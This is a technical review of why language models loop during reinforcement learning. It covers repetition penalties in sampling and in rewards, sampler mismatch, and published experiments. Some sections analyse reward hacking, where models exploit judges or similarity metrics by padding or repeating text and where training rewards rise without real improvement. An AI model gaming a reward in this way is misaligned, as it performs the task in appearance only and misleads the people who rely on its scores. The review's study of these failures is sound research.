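They also report that charging the repeated tokens worked better than taking one amount off the reward for the whole response. If a good solution ends in a loop, a single deduction lowers the advantage of the good part too. A charge on particular tokens tells the learner where the problem is, but only if PPO keeps it local. PPO's advantages add up later rewards, and with the usual discount of 1, every token before the loop receives the full charge. The researchers therefore gave the repetition charge its own discount, $\gamma_p$,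 separate from the discount $\gamma_c$ on the cosine reward:

$$A_t = \sum_{l}\left(\gamma_c^{\,l}\, r^{\text{cos}}_{t+l} + \gamma_p^{\,l}\, r^{\text{rep}}_{t+l}\right) - V(s_t)$$

With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, a repetition penalty has 37% of its full weight on the token 100 positions earlier and under 1% on the token 500 positions earlier. A loop of 5,000 repeated tokens can therefore lower any token's advantage by at most 5, compared with 250 without the discount.

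The table gives percentage accuracy for three values of $\gamma_p$, with no discount on the cosine reward. The columns cover two sets of mathematics problems, a set of university-level science questions that require theorems, and a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Discount on the repetition charge | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
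| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

A discount of 0.999 was best on three of the four benchmarks, but the largest gain over no discount was 2.3 points, and 0.99, the most local setting, did worse than no discount on three benchmarks. This is modest support for penalizing repetition locally. Discounting the cosine reward as well had a much clearer effect. With both discounts at 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.9%, below the 50.4% the model had before reinforcement learning. The model switched approaches more often and gave up on them sooner, presumably because early steps towards a correct answer no longer received much credit.

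### Judges that overlook redundancy

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write short fiction in two ways. In the existing method, Rubrics as Rewards, a language model scores each story between 0 and 1 against a fixed list of criteria. In the paper's new method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares two stories at a time on one criterion, and each story's reward depends on how many comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13.

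Motwani and colleagues measured repeated n-grams in the stories, with lower scores meaning less repetition. Training with Rubrics as Rewards raised the starting model's score by 18%, from 11.51 to 13.58, while training with the new method lowered it by 35%, from 11.51 to 7.52. They attribute the increase to reward hacking, arguing that models exploit judges' insensitivity to redundant wording.

There is good evidence that the fixed rubric led to some kind of reward hacking. The training reward rose steadily almost to the maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. Some of the trained model's stories also contained stray symbols and non-English tokens. In separate runs that trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

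The evidence that the judge rewarded repetition is weaker. Motwani and colleagues cite Holtzman and colleagues for the link, but that work studied how GPT-2 loops under different decoding methods and involved no reinforcement learning. Lower entropy could also have increased repetition, even if the judge gave repetitive answers lower scores. By the end of training with the fixed rubric, the policy's entropy had fallen to 73% of its starting value, compared with 93% under the new method. A policy with lower entropy samples more like a model at a low temperature, and lowering the temperature made GPT-2 repeat itself more.

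The new method also combined two changes, pairwise comparisons and the gradual introduction of criteria, and the repetition scores do not separate their effects. None of the 13 criteria mentions repetition, so the fall from 11.51 to 7.52 did not require an explicit penalty. It could have come from higher entropy, criteria such as originality and control of the prose, or a judge that detects repetition more easily when two stories are side by side. An n-gram score can also rise because different stories share stock phrases, even if no story repeats itself.

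The published scores are averages for whole models, so they can't show whether the judge rewards repetition. Testing that would require the judge's scores for repetitive and non-repetitive stories written to the same prompt, or for the same stories before and after an editor removed the repeated phrases. If the edited stories scored lower, the judge would be rewarding the repetition, whereas equal scores would mean that it wasn't and that falling entropy was the more likely cause.

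Some rewards, by design, don't measure repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that compare two answers, write a critique of them and then choose the better one. The usual reward depends only on the choice, so a vague, formulaic critique followed by the right choice earns 1, the same as a precise critique followed by that choice.

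A model trained in this way used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques of a validation set, while a model whose reward also compared its critiques with human ones used 4,436. Wang and colleagues describe the narrower vocabulary as superficial and templated. The repetition is mostly across responses, and the reward neither encouraged nor prevented it. The reward also failed to detect poor reasoning, since 20–30% of correct choices by several leading models came with flawed critiques.

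When a model is trained to write critiques similar to human ones, it can learn to exploit the measure of similarity, even if that measure works well on existing critiques. Recall is the share of the human's points that appear in the model's critique, precision is the share of the model's points that match the human's, and F1 combines the two. When GPT-5 mini extracted and matched the main points, recall and F1 were equally accurate (85.7%) at identifying good critiques in a set of 49 labelled examples. Wang and colleagues chose F1, partly because recall tended to cause reward hacking.

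Suppose a human critique contains two points and the model makes two, one of which matches. Recall, precision and F1 are all 0.5, which just misses the threshold for a bonus. If the model adds eight more points and one of them matches, recall rises to 1, which would earn the bonus, but F1 falls to 0.33. A reward based on recall therefore encourages the model to list many different complaints. It neither rewards nor penalizes repeating the same complaint, because recall counts each human point once.

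F1 could reward repetition if the extraction step counted each copy of a point separately. Nine more copies of the matching point would raise precision from 0.5 to 10/11 and F1 to 0.65, enough to earn the bonus. Merging duplicate points before scoring would remove this incentive.

A higher average reward can be misleading. In a small experiment in *Manifold Percolation*, Tong (2025) used PPO to train TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on film reviews with a sentiment-based reward. A second run added a term that kept the meaning of its text close to the original model's. At step 300, a sample from the plain PPO run turned into "ARCHARARCHAR" and continued that way to the end, while a sample from the second run remained coherent. The plain run had the higher average reward, which Tong interprets as reward hacking through repetition.

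That may be right for another output he mentions, "Good good good", which a sentiment scorer could rate highly. It's less convincing for "ARCHAR", which expresses no sentiment and follows a mostly hostile review. The two samples are almost identical until the loop starts, so the shared text is probably the prompt, and the model from the plain run may have looped from the first token it generated.

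The average reward also covers every response in the run, so it can rise because ordinary responses score better while a few others collapse. Tong does not report the reward for the looping response or for a normal continuation of the same prompt, so the example shows that PPO training can end in severe repetition, but not that the repetition earned the higher reward.

### Loops that earn nothing

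A response that loops until it reaches the token cap usually contains no final answer, so a rule-based checker gives it zero, the same as a wrong answer. This looping is not reward hacking, because it makes the response worse and either lowers the measured reward or leaves it unchanged.

Some of these loops are already present when reinforcement learning begins. Li and colleagues found that models loop more when their training text contains more repetition, and example answers in supervised fine-tuning could have the same effect. Reinforcement learning corrects looping only when the sampler produces a loop and a better response earns more, and the gradient formula shows that this correction is weak for rare loops. If every response to a prompt loops, there is no better response to reinforce, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero and the reward does nothing to reduce looping.

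A simple way to identify inherited loops is to count them before the first update, using the same prompts, sampling settings and token cap as in training. If the rate is already high and stays level during training, reinforcement learning did not cause the loops, but it failed to remove them. If the rate rises, the test can show whether the reward is responsible.

Optimisation can also break down, so that responses grow longer even though they earn no reward. This probably happened in the runs that led Yeo and colleagues to design the cosine reward. Correct answers earned 1 whatever their length, and responses that reached the context limit before answering earned 0. Even so, responses from both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B grew to the limit, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Perhaps longer reasoning helped at first, so training kept making the models less likely to stop, and the extra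 length didn't reduce the reward until responses started to hit the limit.

The limit seemed to have some effect, since the share of responses exceeding it levelled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues point out that normalising rewards or advantages can penalise overlong responses even without an explicit penalty. They report response lengths and accuracy for these runs, but not how much of the text was repetition. The test can still rule out reward hacking as the explanation for any loops that ran to the limit, because such a response could never receive a higher reward than one that finished.

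Loops can also persist because the loss excludes them. Some training recipes ignore responses that reach the token cap because a sound solution may have needed more room. Suppose a GRPO group has eight responses: five correct, two wrong and one that loops to the cap. With rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the loop's advantage is about −1.29, so training would normally make it less likely. If the loss excludes that response, its tokens contribute nothing to the update.

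The looping response receives a lower reward than the correct ones, but the exclusion keeps this difference out of the update. To tell whether training discourages looping, one must therefore compare the advantages that reach the loss, not just the rewards. This effect of the exclusion follows from the update rule, but experiments would have to count loops with and without the exclusion to show how much it contributes to looping in practice. Adding a repetition penalty would not help with these responses, because the exclusion removes the penalty from the update too.

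## What happens when a repetition penalty is applied to sampling during training?

When a model starts to loop during training, a quick fix is to turn on a repetition penalty in the program that generates the rollouts. Outside training, the penalty changes only the generated text. During training, that text is also the data for the next update, and the update rule assumes that it was sampled from the policy itself, which is no longer true once a penalty is applied. The penalty also keeps loops out of the rollouts, so training has fewer chances to discourage them through the reward.

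No one appears to have published a controlled comparison of PPO or GRPO with and without a sampling penalty. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) reports the closest test, but of a repetition term in the reward. The evidence on sampling penalties consists of derivations from the update rule, experiments with other kinds of sampler mismatch, and one practitioner's training log.

### Learning the penalty or learning to repeat

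In the earlier three-token example, token A has already appeared, while B and C are new. The policy $\pi$ gives them probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. A multiplicative penalty of 1.2 produces a sampler $\mu$ with probabilities of 0.735, 0.194 and 0.071.

Suppose every sampled token receives the same advantage $c$. If the sampler draws token $a$, a small gradient step changes the logits in proportion to $c(e_a - \pi)$, where $e_a$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the others. Averaging over the sampler's choices gives

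$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] \propto c\,(\mu - \pi)$$

Without a penalty, $\mu$ equals $\pi$ and the average change is zero, so a constant baseline is harmless in ordinary training. With the penalty, the average changes per unit of $c$ are −0.109 for A, +0.080 for B and +0.029 for C.

A positive $c$ therefore moves the policy towards the sampler. The model learns the penalty, and A becomes less likely even when the penalty is off. A negative $c$ pushes the model towards repeating A. Neither effect depends on whether repeating A made the response better or worse. This is a theoretical derivation that treats the logits in each context as separate numbers. A real network shares its weights across contexts, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

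The drift continues after the policy has absorbed the penalty, because the sampler applies the penalty again to the updated policy in the next batch. With a presence penalty, A's probability keeps falling towards 0 if the advantage is constant and positive. If the advantage is constant and negative, the probability keeps rising towards 1, making loops hard to escape.

The pull is also weakest on established loops. A presence penalty of 1 lowers A's sampling probability from 0.844 to 0.665 but a looping token's only from 0.999 to 0.997, and the looping token's drift is about 100 times smaller. A model trained this way would mostly learn to avoid reusing words where it was undecided, including where reusing the word was right.

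### Why the advantages don't cancel out

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so it might seem that there is no constant advantage to worry about. But responses differ in length, and many implementations give every token the same weight. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, call the resulting average the net advantage. With equal token weights, it is

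$$N = \frac{\sum_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the length of response $i$ and $A_i$ its advantage.

In a group with two correct answers of 300 tokens (advantage +1) and two wrong ones of 900 tokens (advantage −1), the average advantage per token is −0.5. If the penalty acts on every token as it does in the example, A's logit rises by 0.054 on average, which makes repetition more likely.

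If the two wrong answers reached the token cap, and the loss excludes them but the baseline still includes them, only the two correct answers contribute to the update. The net advantage is then +1, and A's logit falls by 0.109. Excluding the wrong answers therefore makes the same four rollouts push the model away from repetition instead of towards it. Dividing each response's loss by its length, as the original GRPO did, makes the net advantage zero as long as the loss excludes nothing.

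Even when the advantages sum to zero, the policy still drifts somewhat if the penalty acts more strongly on bad responses than on good ones. This is plausible because a rambling wrong answer reuses more words than a concise correct one. The negative advantages would then fall mostly where the sampler differs most from the policy, and training would push the policy towards repetition overall.

### Which probabilities the learner records

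PPO and GRPO need the probability each token had when the sampler drew it. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios that depend on this number. The mismatch ratio is the learner's probability before the update divided by the sampler's. The update ratio is the importance ratio that PPO normally clips.

There are three common ways to get the sampler's probability. The learner can run the finished text through its own copy of the model, the generating program can return the probability computed before the penalty, or it can return the one computed after. The table shows the result of each for the three-token example when the learner weights each token by the mismatch ratio.

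| Probability recorded | Value for A | Mismatch ratio for A | Mismatch ratio for B and C | Average change in A's logit per unit of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed by the learner | 0.844 | 1 | 1 | −0.109 |
| Returned from before the penalty | 0.844 | 1 | 1 | −0.109 |
| Returned from after the penalty | 0.735 | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0 |

The ratios reflect the penalty only with the last method. With the other two, every ratio is 1, and the update treats the text as if it had been sampled from the policy without the penalty. An importance-sampling correction makes no difference if it uses probabilities computed before the penalty is applied.

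It's easy to end up in this situation. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that vLLM's newer engine could not directly return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, so they wrote a patch to add this. According to Wang and colleagues, vLLM still returned probabilities from before truncation by default in 2026.

The usual monitoring can also miss the penalty. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes the mismatch measures that verl, a widely used training framework, logs at every step. These include estimates of the KL divergence between sampler and learner and of the variance of the token-level ratios. In the three-token example, the two estimates should be 0.039 and 0.061, but both will be about zero if the generating program returns probabilities from before the penalty. A low reading therefore shows that the two programs agree about the unpenalised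 model, but it does not rule out a penalty applied afterwards.

Even without a penalty, the choice between recomputed and returned probabilities matters, because the generating program and the learner round numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) built a generator whose probabilities match the learner's exactly and compared it with vLLM. In GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the training reward stayed around 0.93 with the exact generator. With vLLM, it eventually collapsed to near zero when using recomputed probabilities and fell to about 0.4 when using returned ones.

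*Every Attention Matters* (2025) also calls recomputing the probabilities biased, because it ignores the difference between the sampling and training programs. It recommends using the probabilities returned by the sampling program, but only after engineers have aligned the two programs numerically. In the paper's own runs, the returned probabilities then gave higher rewards late in training. A repetition penalty deliberately makes the two distributions differ, so numerical alignment cannot remove the gap.

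These collapses came from differences that were tiny on average, so it is risky to assume that a small mismatch is harmless. They don't prove that a penalty is worse, because rounding errors and penalties affect different tokens and could have different cumulative effects.

### What importance ratios can correct

A soft penalty lowers a token's probability without making it zero. If the learner weights each sampled token by $\pi/\mu$, the average update is

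$$c \sum_v \mu_v \frac{\pi_v}{\mu_v}(e_v - \pi) = c\,(\pi - \pi) = 0$$

The sampler draws A too rarely, so each A counts as 1.15 samples. It draws B and C too often, so each of them counts as 0.59. This weighting removes the constant drift and leaves only the differences in reward.

This requires exact ratios, but most training recipes limit them. Suppose the learner puts the penalised probability directly into PPO's objective, with the usual clip at 0.8 and 1.2. Before the first training step, B and C already have ratios of 0.59. If their advantage is negative, they contribute no gradient, just as if earlier updates had already lowered their probabilities far enough, and only A contributes. A constant negative advantage then lowers A's logit by 0.132 per unit, whereas exact ratios would leave it unchanged.

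With a penalty of 1.3, A's ratio rises to 1.24. A positive advantage on A then contributes no gradient either, and a constant positive advantage also lowers A's logit by 0.132. In this example, clipping moves the model towards learning the penalty whatever the sign of the advantage, even though the ratios are correct. Keeping the mismatch ratio outside the clip avoids this.

Truncated importance sampling, which Yao and colleagues propose for numerical mismatch, keeps the weight separate but caps it at a maximum. The cap rarely matters for rounding errors, but it can matter a lot for a penalty, because Hollows found that a penalty of 1.3 could divide an already used token's odds by about 300 on one model. If the policy gives such a token a probability of 0.9, the sampler gives it 0.029 and its exact weight is 31, so a cap of 2 would discard most of the correction.

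The token-level ratio also corrects only the choice of the next token. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out, it does not reweight the text that came before. That text also comes from the penalised sampler, and the policy might rarely have produced it. Correcting for this would mean multiplying the ratios of all the earlier tokens. In the three-token example, the average squared ratio is only 1.06, but over 100 such choices the average squared product is about 370, so a few rollouts would dominate the estimate and most would barely affect it.

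An n-gram ban is worse, because it sets some probabilities to exactly zero. If a ban forbids A, the sampler chooses only between B and C, with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Without correction, A's logit falls by 0.844 per unit of $c$. The exact importance ratio for both B and C is 0.156, the share of the policy's probability that the ban leaves available. Weighting by this ratio shrinks the drift to −0.132 but can't remove it, because A is never sampled and so nothing offsets the fall in its logit. Wang and colleagues prove for truncation that importance ratios multiply the drift by the remaining probability without changing its direction, and that no nonzero weighting of the sampled tokens makes the average change in the logits zero. The proof relies only on some tokens having zero probability, so it applies to a ban too.

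Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned off top-p truncation in their *Stale but Stable* experiments for a related reason. The link between importance ratios and the distance between two policies holds only if the sampler can draw every token the policy could produce. They also stress that PPO's clip applies only to the sampled token, so it doesn't limit how far the rest of the distribution moves.

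A very strong soft penalty is effectively a ban. A frequency penalty that has lowered a comma's logit by 30 divides its odds by about $10^{13}$. An exact correction exists in theory, but it depends on giving enormous weight to a comma that the sampler will, in practice, never draw.

### Applying the same penalty in the learner

The cleaner fix is for the learner to apply the sampler's penalty to its own logits before computing each token's probability, using the tokens that had appeared up to that point. It then differentiates $\log\mu$, the penalized log-probability, instead of the unpenalized $\log\pi$. The average of this gradient under $\mu$ is zero, so a constant advantage causes no drift. This works for bans as well as soft penalties, because the learner also assigns zero probability to tokens that the sampler could not produce.

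Developers already do the equivalent for other sampling settings. For temperature, the learner divides its logits by the sampler's $T$. For top-k and top-p, it rescales its probabilities over the tokens that the sampler kept. Wang and colleagues identify DeepSeek-V3.2 as one model trained this way, using the sampler's record of allowed tokens. A repetition penalty is more complicated to reproduce because its effect on each token depends on the preceding text. The learner has that text, so it can reconstruct the token counts, but it must also match details such as whether the penalty counts tokens in the prompt.

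Replaying the penalty has a drawback that replaying a mild truncation mostly lacks. Training optimises the model with the penalty on, so the raw model can drift to compensate. Suppose the best probability for A is 0.844. With a penalty of 1.2, training can reach it by raising A's logit from 4 to 4.8, because 4.8 divided by 1.2 is 4. If someone later runs the model without the penalty, A's probability is 0.923, and the model would repeat itself more than it did before training. The model should therefore always run with the penalty it was trained with.

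### Experiments with truncation and temperature

The best measurements of sampler mismatch come from the October 2026 preprint by Wang and colleagues. They call a sampler sharper than the policy if it shifts probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones, and flatter if it does the reverse. Top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1 make a sampler sharper, while temperatures above 1 make it flatter.

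Their main theorem concerns entropy. For a constant advantage $c$ and a step of size $\eta$, the expected change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H = -\eta\, c\, \delta, \qquad \delta = \sum_v (\mu_v - \pi_v)\,\pi_v(\log \pi_v + H)$$

They prove that $\delta$ is always positive for a sharper sampler and always negative for a flatter one. A positive net advantage therefore lowers entropy under top-p sampling and raises it under a high temperature. A negative net advantage has the opposite effects.

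The test used Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, with GRPO-style training on mathematics problems. About 30% of responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. One rule for handling these responses excluded them from the loss but counted them as zeros in the baseline, which gave a net advantage of about +0.30. The other rule treated them as ordinary failures, which gave a net advantage of about −0.08. The table shows how fast entropy changed, in thousandths of a nat per training step.

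| Sampler | Cut-off responses excluded | Cut-off responses counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| The same, with the learner rescaled to match | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Temperature 0.7 | −13.5 | +20.3 |
| Temperature 1.2 | +21.5 | −11.6 |

The effect had the predicted sign in every mismatched case and nearly vanished when the learner matched the sampler. Under truncation, exact token-level importance ratios left 98% of the difference between the two rules, because the kept tokens had 99% of the probability and so the ratios were close to 1. Taking four clipped updates per batch, as PPO often does, made the difference seven times larger.

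In longer runs with truncated sampling, this drift lowered accuracy on held-out problems from 45.8% at the start to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50, with cut-off responses counted as failures. When the learner's distribution matched the sampler's, accuracy reached 69.2% after 100 steps. Setting the net advantage to zero delayed the explosion in entropy by 17 or 18 steps but did not prevent it, because wrong answers tended to pass through less certain positions, where truncation changed the distribution more.

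A 9-billion-parameter model gave a similar result over ten steps. Its score fell from 78.7% to 75.3% with the uncorrected rule, but rose to 84.2% when the learner matched the truncated sampler and to 84.0% without truncation. All of these runs began from a model already trained for 20 steps with the uncorrected rule, so some of the improvement may be recovery from earlier damage. The effect also varies between models. In OLMo-3-7B, entropy responded about an eighth as strongly to a drift of similar size.

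The problem also occurs outside laboratory settings. Wang and colleagues surveyed 123 technical reports and public recipes, along with the code of the main training frameworks. Of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sampled during training, 7 had a mismatch that the learner did not correct. Most reports on large models did not disclose how they sampled, so the survey is weak evidence about production systems. The training framework verl defaults to a temperature of 1 and no truncation.

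*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check with an even simpler update. The model was trained only on its own correct, short responses, which amounts to giving every token in them the same positive advantage. With rollouts sampled at temperatures of 0.3 or 0.6, responses became too short and accuracy fell or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept increasing. Training was stable only at a temperature of 1. This fits the idea that a constant positive advantage pulls the policy towards the sampler that produced the data, although the runs also used top-p at 0.95, which complicates the comparison at high temperatures.

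None of these experiments used a repetition penalty, and the theorem about entropy doesn't carry over directly, because a sampler with a repetition penalty can be sharper than the policy, flatter, or neither, depending on which tokens have appeared. In the three-token example, penalising A flattens the distribution, because A is the most likely token, so a positive constant advantage raises entropy. If B had appeared instead, the same penalty would cut B's probability from 0.114 to 0.085 and raise those of A and C. The resulting sampler would be neither sharper nor flatter than the policy, and the formula for $\delta$ shows that a positive constant advantage would lower entropy. A long response contains many positions of both kinds, so theory alone doesn't determine whether entropy rises or falls overall.

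The more basic result that a constant advantage moves the policy by $c(\mu-\pi)$ does carry over. The experiments show that this drift can be large enough to ruin a training run when the mismatch comes from truncation. Nobody has measured how large it is for a typical repetition penalty.

### One practitioner's training log

*Iteration 30. Solve RL Collapse* (2025) is a working log from a project on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The project used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write programs that solve the puzzles, with responses capped at 1,024 tokens. After about 5,000 steps, the responses grew until they hit the cap, the model kept repeating the same text, and the reward collapsed.

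The author suspected the reward, which might have favoured bad code because it distinguished between code that could and could not be parsed. Simplifying the reward didn't help, and a repetition penalty of 1.05 didn't either, whether cut-off responses were excluded from the loss or included. Continuing earlier runs with these settings sometimes prevented a collapse, but then the reward did not improve.

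A new kind of failure appeared in a later set of runs with a penalty of 1.02, where the cut-off responses contained gibberish instead of repeated phrases. The author suspected that the model got one token wrong and then could not continue coherently. Storing the weights at full precision did not solve this. Raising the KL penalty seemed to delay the cut-off responses, but they eventually appeared.

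A penalty can cause that kind of error at many points in code, because many of the tokens have to repeat. Suppose the right token has already appeared and has a logit of 20 and a probability of 0.9999, and all the alternatives are new. A penalty of 1.05 lowers its logit by 0.95 and multiplies the chance of a wrong token by about 2.6. Over 400 tokens, roughly the average length of a solution in this project, the chance of at least one such error rises from 4% to 10%. With a penalty of 1.02, it rises to about 6%. In training, the update treats each wrong token as the policy's own choice and reinforces it whenever the program still succeeds.

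That is only a possible explanation. No two runs in the log differ only in the penalty, and the later runs also had twice the learning rate and different rewards, because the author was trying to provoke a collapse. The gibberish could have come from the collapse, and the penalty may only have kept it from taking the form of loops. The log shows that a mild sampling penalty is not a reliable cure, but it can't show that the penalty did harm. The author's next steps include trying a frequency penalty and penalizing repeated n-grams in the reward.

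### Loops that the reward never reaches

Reinforcement learning corrects only the loops that it samples, so if the repetition penalty prevents every loop in the rollouts, there are none to correct. The model's own tendency to loop can then survive training and reappear when someone runs the model without the penalty. This follows from the update rule, but no published experiment seems to have measured it.

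The earlier formula for the direct effect of the reward shows how much the penalty could weaken the gradient against looping. Suppose the policy on its own would loop in 20% of responses, and looping lowers the reward by 0.5. Without a penalty, the gradient against looping is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times (-0.5) = -0.08$. Now suppose the penalty reduces loops in the rollouts to 0.1%. If the learner uses the average reward as a baseline and doesn't correct for the mismatch between the sampler and the policy, the gradient depends on how often the sampler loops. It shrinks to about −0.0005, which is 160 times weaker, even though the policy's own tendency to loop is unchanged.

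In GRPO with groups of eight responses, 83% of groups would contain at least one loop without the penalty, but only 0.8% would with it. Comparing responses within a group that has no loops gives no information about looping. Exact importance weights would restore the missing signal on average by counting each loop 200 times, but a batch of 1,000 rollouts would contain only about one loop, so the estimate would be very noisy.

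The model might still learn to avoid loops indirectly. If the net advantage is positive, the drift teaches the model to imitate the penalty, and what it learns about reusing words in ordinary text may generalise to loops. But the penalised rollouts rarely contain text that has already begun to loop, which is where self-reinforcement is strongest, so training would hardly ever act on those contexts directly.

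There is still a reasonable case for using a sampling penalty as a form of exploration. GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when every response loops. If a penalty lets two out of eight responses finish with the right answer, the group provides a useful signal, and the update raises the probability of the tokens that led away from the loop.

Correcting the mismatch weakens this benefit. If the policy gives a looping token a probability of 0.9 and the penalty lowers it to 0.029, the exact correction gives every alternative a weight of only 0.10, so the token that escaped the loop counts for a tenth of what it would without the correction. Leaving out the correction keeps the full signal but doesn't remove the drift. Replaying the penalty in the learner removes the drift and keeps the signal at nearly full strength, but it trains a model that may need the penalty permanently.

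Engineers can at least detect the exposure problem with little extra work, by regularly sampling responses to held-out prompts with the penalty turned off and counting the loops. If loops become rare in the rollouts but stay common in these unpenalised samples, the penalty is suppressing them and the model has not learned to avoid them.

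## Does penalising repetition in the reward work?

A repetition term in the reward doesn't change the sampler, so the rollouts still come from the policy itself and there is no sampler mismatch to correct. If the policy tends to loop, loops appear in the rollouts, the term lowers their reward, and the update makes them less likely. If training succeeds, the model doesn't need a repetition penalty when it generates text.

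A penalty that grows with the amount of looping can also give GRPO a training signal when every response to a prompt loops and fails. Correctness alone gives no signal in that case because all the responses get the same reward, but with the penalty, responses that loop less get higher rewards. The effect is still weak when loops are rare.

Published results are mixed. Adding a repetition penalty to the reward made one model's training steadier, lowered another's accuracy by up to 9 points, and sharply reduced an agent's loops without helping it solve more tasks. The effect depends largely on how repetition is defined and how much weight the penalty has.

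### Counting repeated n-grams

The usual formula subtracts the share of n-grams that are repeats:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - w\left(1 - \frac{D_n}{N_n}\right)$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the task, $D_n$ is the number of different n-grams in the response, $N_n$ is their total number, including repeats, and $w$ is the weight. The table applies the formula with $n=3$ to three texts of 18 words each, counting every word or number as one token and ignoring punctuation.

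| | Text | Distinct 3-grams out of 16 | Repeated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | "29 is not divisible by 2", written three times | 6 | 0.625 |
| Proof | "29 is not divisible by 2, 29 is not divisible by 3, 29 is not divisible by 5" | 10 | 0.375 |
| Paraphrased loop | "29 is not divisible by 2, 2 does not divide 29, dividing 29 by 2 leaves a remainder" | 16 | 0 |

The proof is complete, because any composite number below 49 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Every line is necessary, yet its penalty is more than half the loop's. The paraphrased loop is as redundant as the plain one but receives no penalty.

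Longer n-grams distinguish the loop from the proof. With $n=6$, the proof scores 0, because every run of six words includes a different divisor, while the loop scores 0.54. But the paraphrased loop is still not penalised, and a model could now avoid the penalty by changing one word in six. Yeo and colleagues used much longer n-grams, penalising only repeated runs of 40 tokens.

The share of repeated n-grams also rises with length. A proof of the same form with 20 divisors would score 0.48, although no line in it is redundant. Long mathematical reasoning reuses symbols and stock phrases, so a penalty on repeated short n-grams tends to favour short responses over equally good longer ones.

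The penalty then lowers the reward for correct responses that repeat themselves. With a weight of 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the proof gets 0.625, while the bare answer "29 is prime" gets 1. If both appear in the same group, the penalty pushes GRPO towards the bare answer and away from the proof. A smaller weight doesn't prevent this when every response in the group is correct, because GRPO's advantages hardly depend on the overall scale of the differences in reward. Lowering the weight helps when the group also contains wrong answers, because correctness then accounts for most of the differences.

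### Thresholds and loop detectors

One way to tolerate ordinary repetition is to penalise it only above a threshold. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO on multiple-choice questions. They adopted the cosine length reward from Yeo and colleagues and saw models lengthen their answers with repeated phrases, so they added a penalty on repeated 3-grams that starts only when the repeated share passes a threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 would exempt the proof and still penalise the loop. However, the right threshold depends on response length, and any repetition below it goes unpenalised.

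The repetition term did not keep training stable. Around step 526, the model began to put double asterisks around nearly every word and to add meaningless filler. The repetition reward dipped then, and the model later recovered. Adly and colleagues credit the recovery to continued training and the combination of rewards. The repetition term probably did not discourage the asterisks, because putting them around every word leaves the share of distinct n-grams unchanged. It also could not discourage loops that ran to the token cap, because this training excluded cut-off responses from the loss.

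*MiroMind-M1* penalises only text inside a detected loop. The penalty is the share of the response that the loop takes up. A response that loops from a quarter of the way through to the end loses 0.75, and one that starts looping three-quarters of the way through loses 0.25. The table shows the effect of this penalty in a group of four responses, one of which is correct.

| Response | Reward without the term | Advantage without the term | Reward with the term | Advantage with the term |
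|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.57 |
| Wrong, no loop | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, late loop | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Wrong, early loop | 0 | −0.58 | −0.75 | −1.18 |

The repetition penalty doubles the pressure against the response that loops early. But because advantages are relative, it also removes all pressure against the wrong answer that doesn't loop and reduces the pressure against the response that loops late.

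*MiroMind-M1* also discards any prompt whose responses are all correct or all wrong. Without this filter, the repetition penalty would be the only source of reward differences when every response is correct. However, the filter also means that the penalty never applies to loops on problems the model always gets wrong, and Yeo and colleagues found more repetition when training accuracy was low.

Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, combined several detectors. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to reason in German, French, Italian or Spanish instead of English. Their term adds up charges for three things:

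- runs of one to five tokens that repeat back to back
- any token that makes up more than 15% of the response
- four or more identical characters in a row

The penalty is the total divided by the square root of the response's length, capped at 1. If the total grows in proportion to the amount of looping text, a loop that fills half of a 10,000-token response receives ten times the penalty of one that fills half of a 100-token response, before the cap is applied.

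Some loops would escape all of these detectors. For example, if a sentence of ten different tokens repeated until the response ended, the response would receive no penalty, because the repeating unit is longer than five tokens and each token makes up only 10% of the text. The 3-gram formula would give this loop almost the maximum penalty.

The weights in this recipe are 1.0 for accuracy, 0.3 for the repetition penalty, 0.2 for using the right language and 0.1 for format. A correct answer scores at least 0.7 however much it repeats, and a wrong answer scores at most 0.3, so the repetition penalty can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

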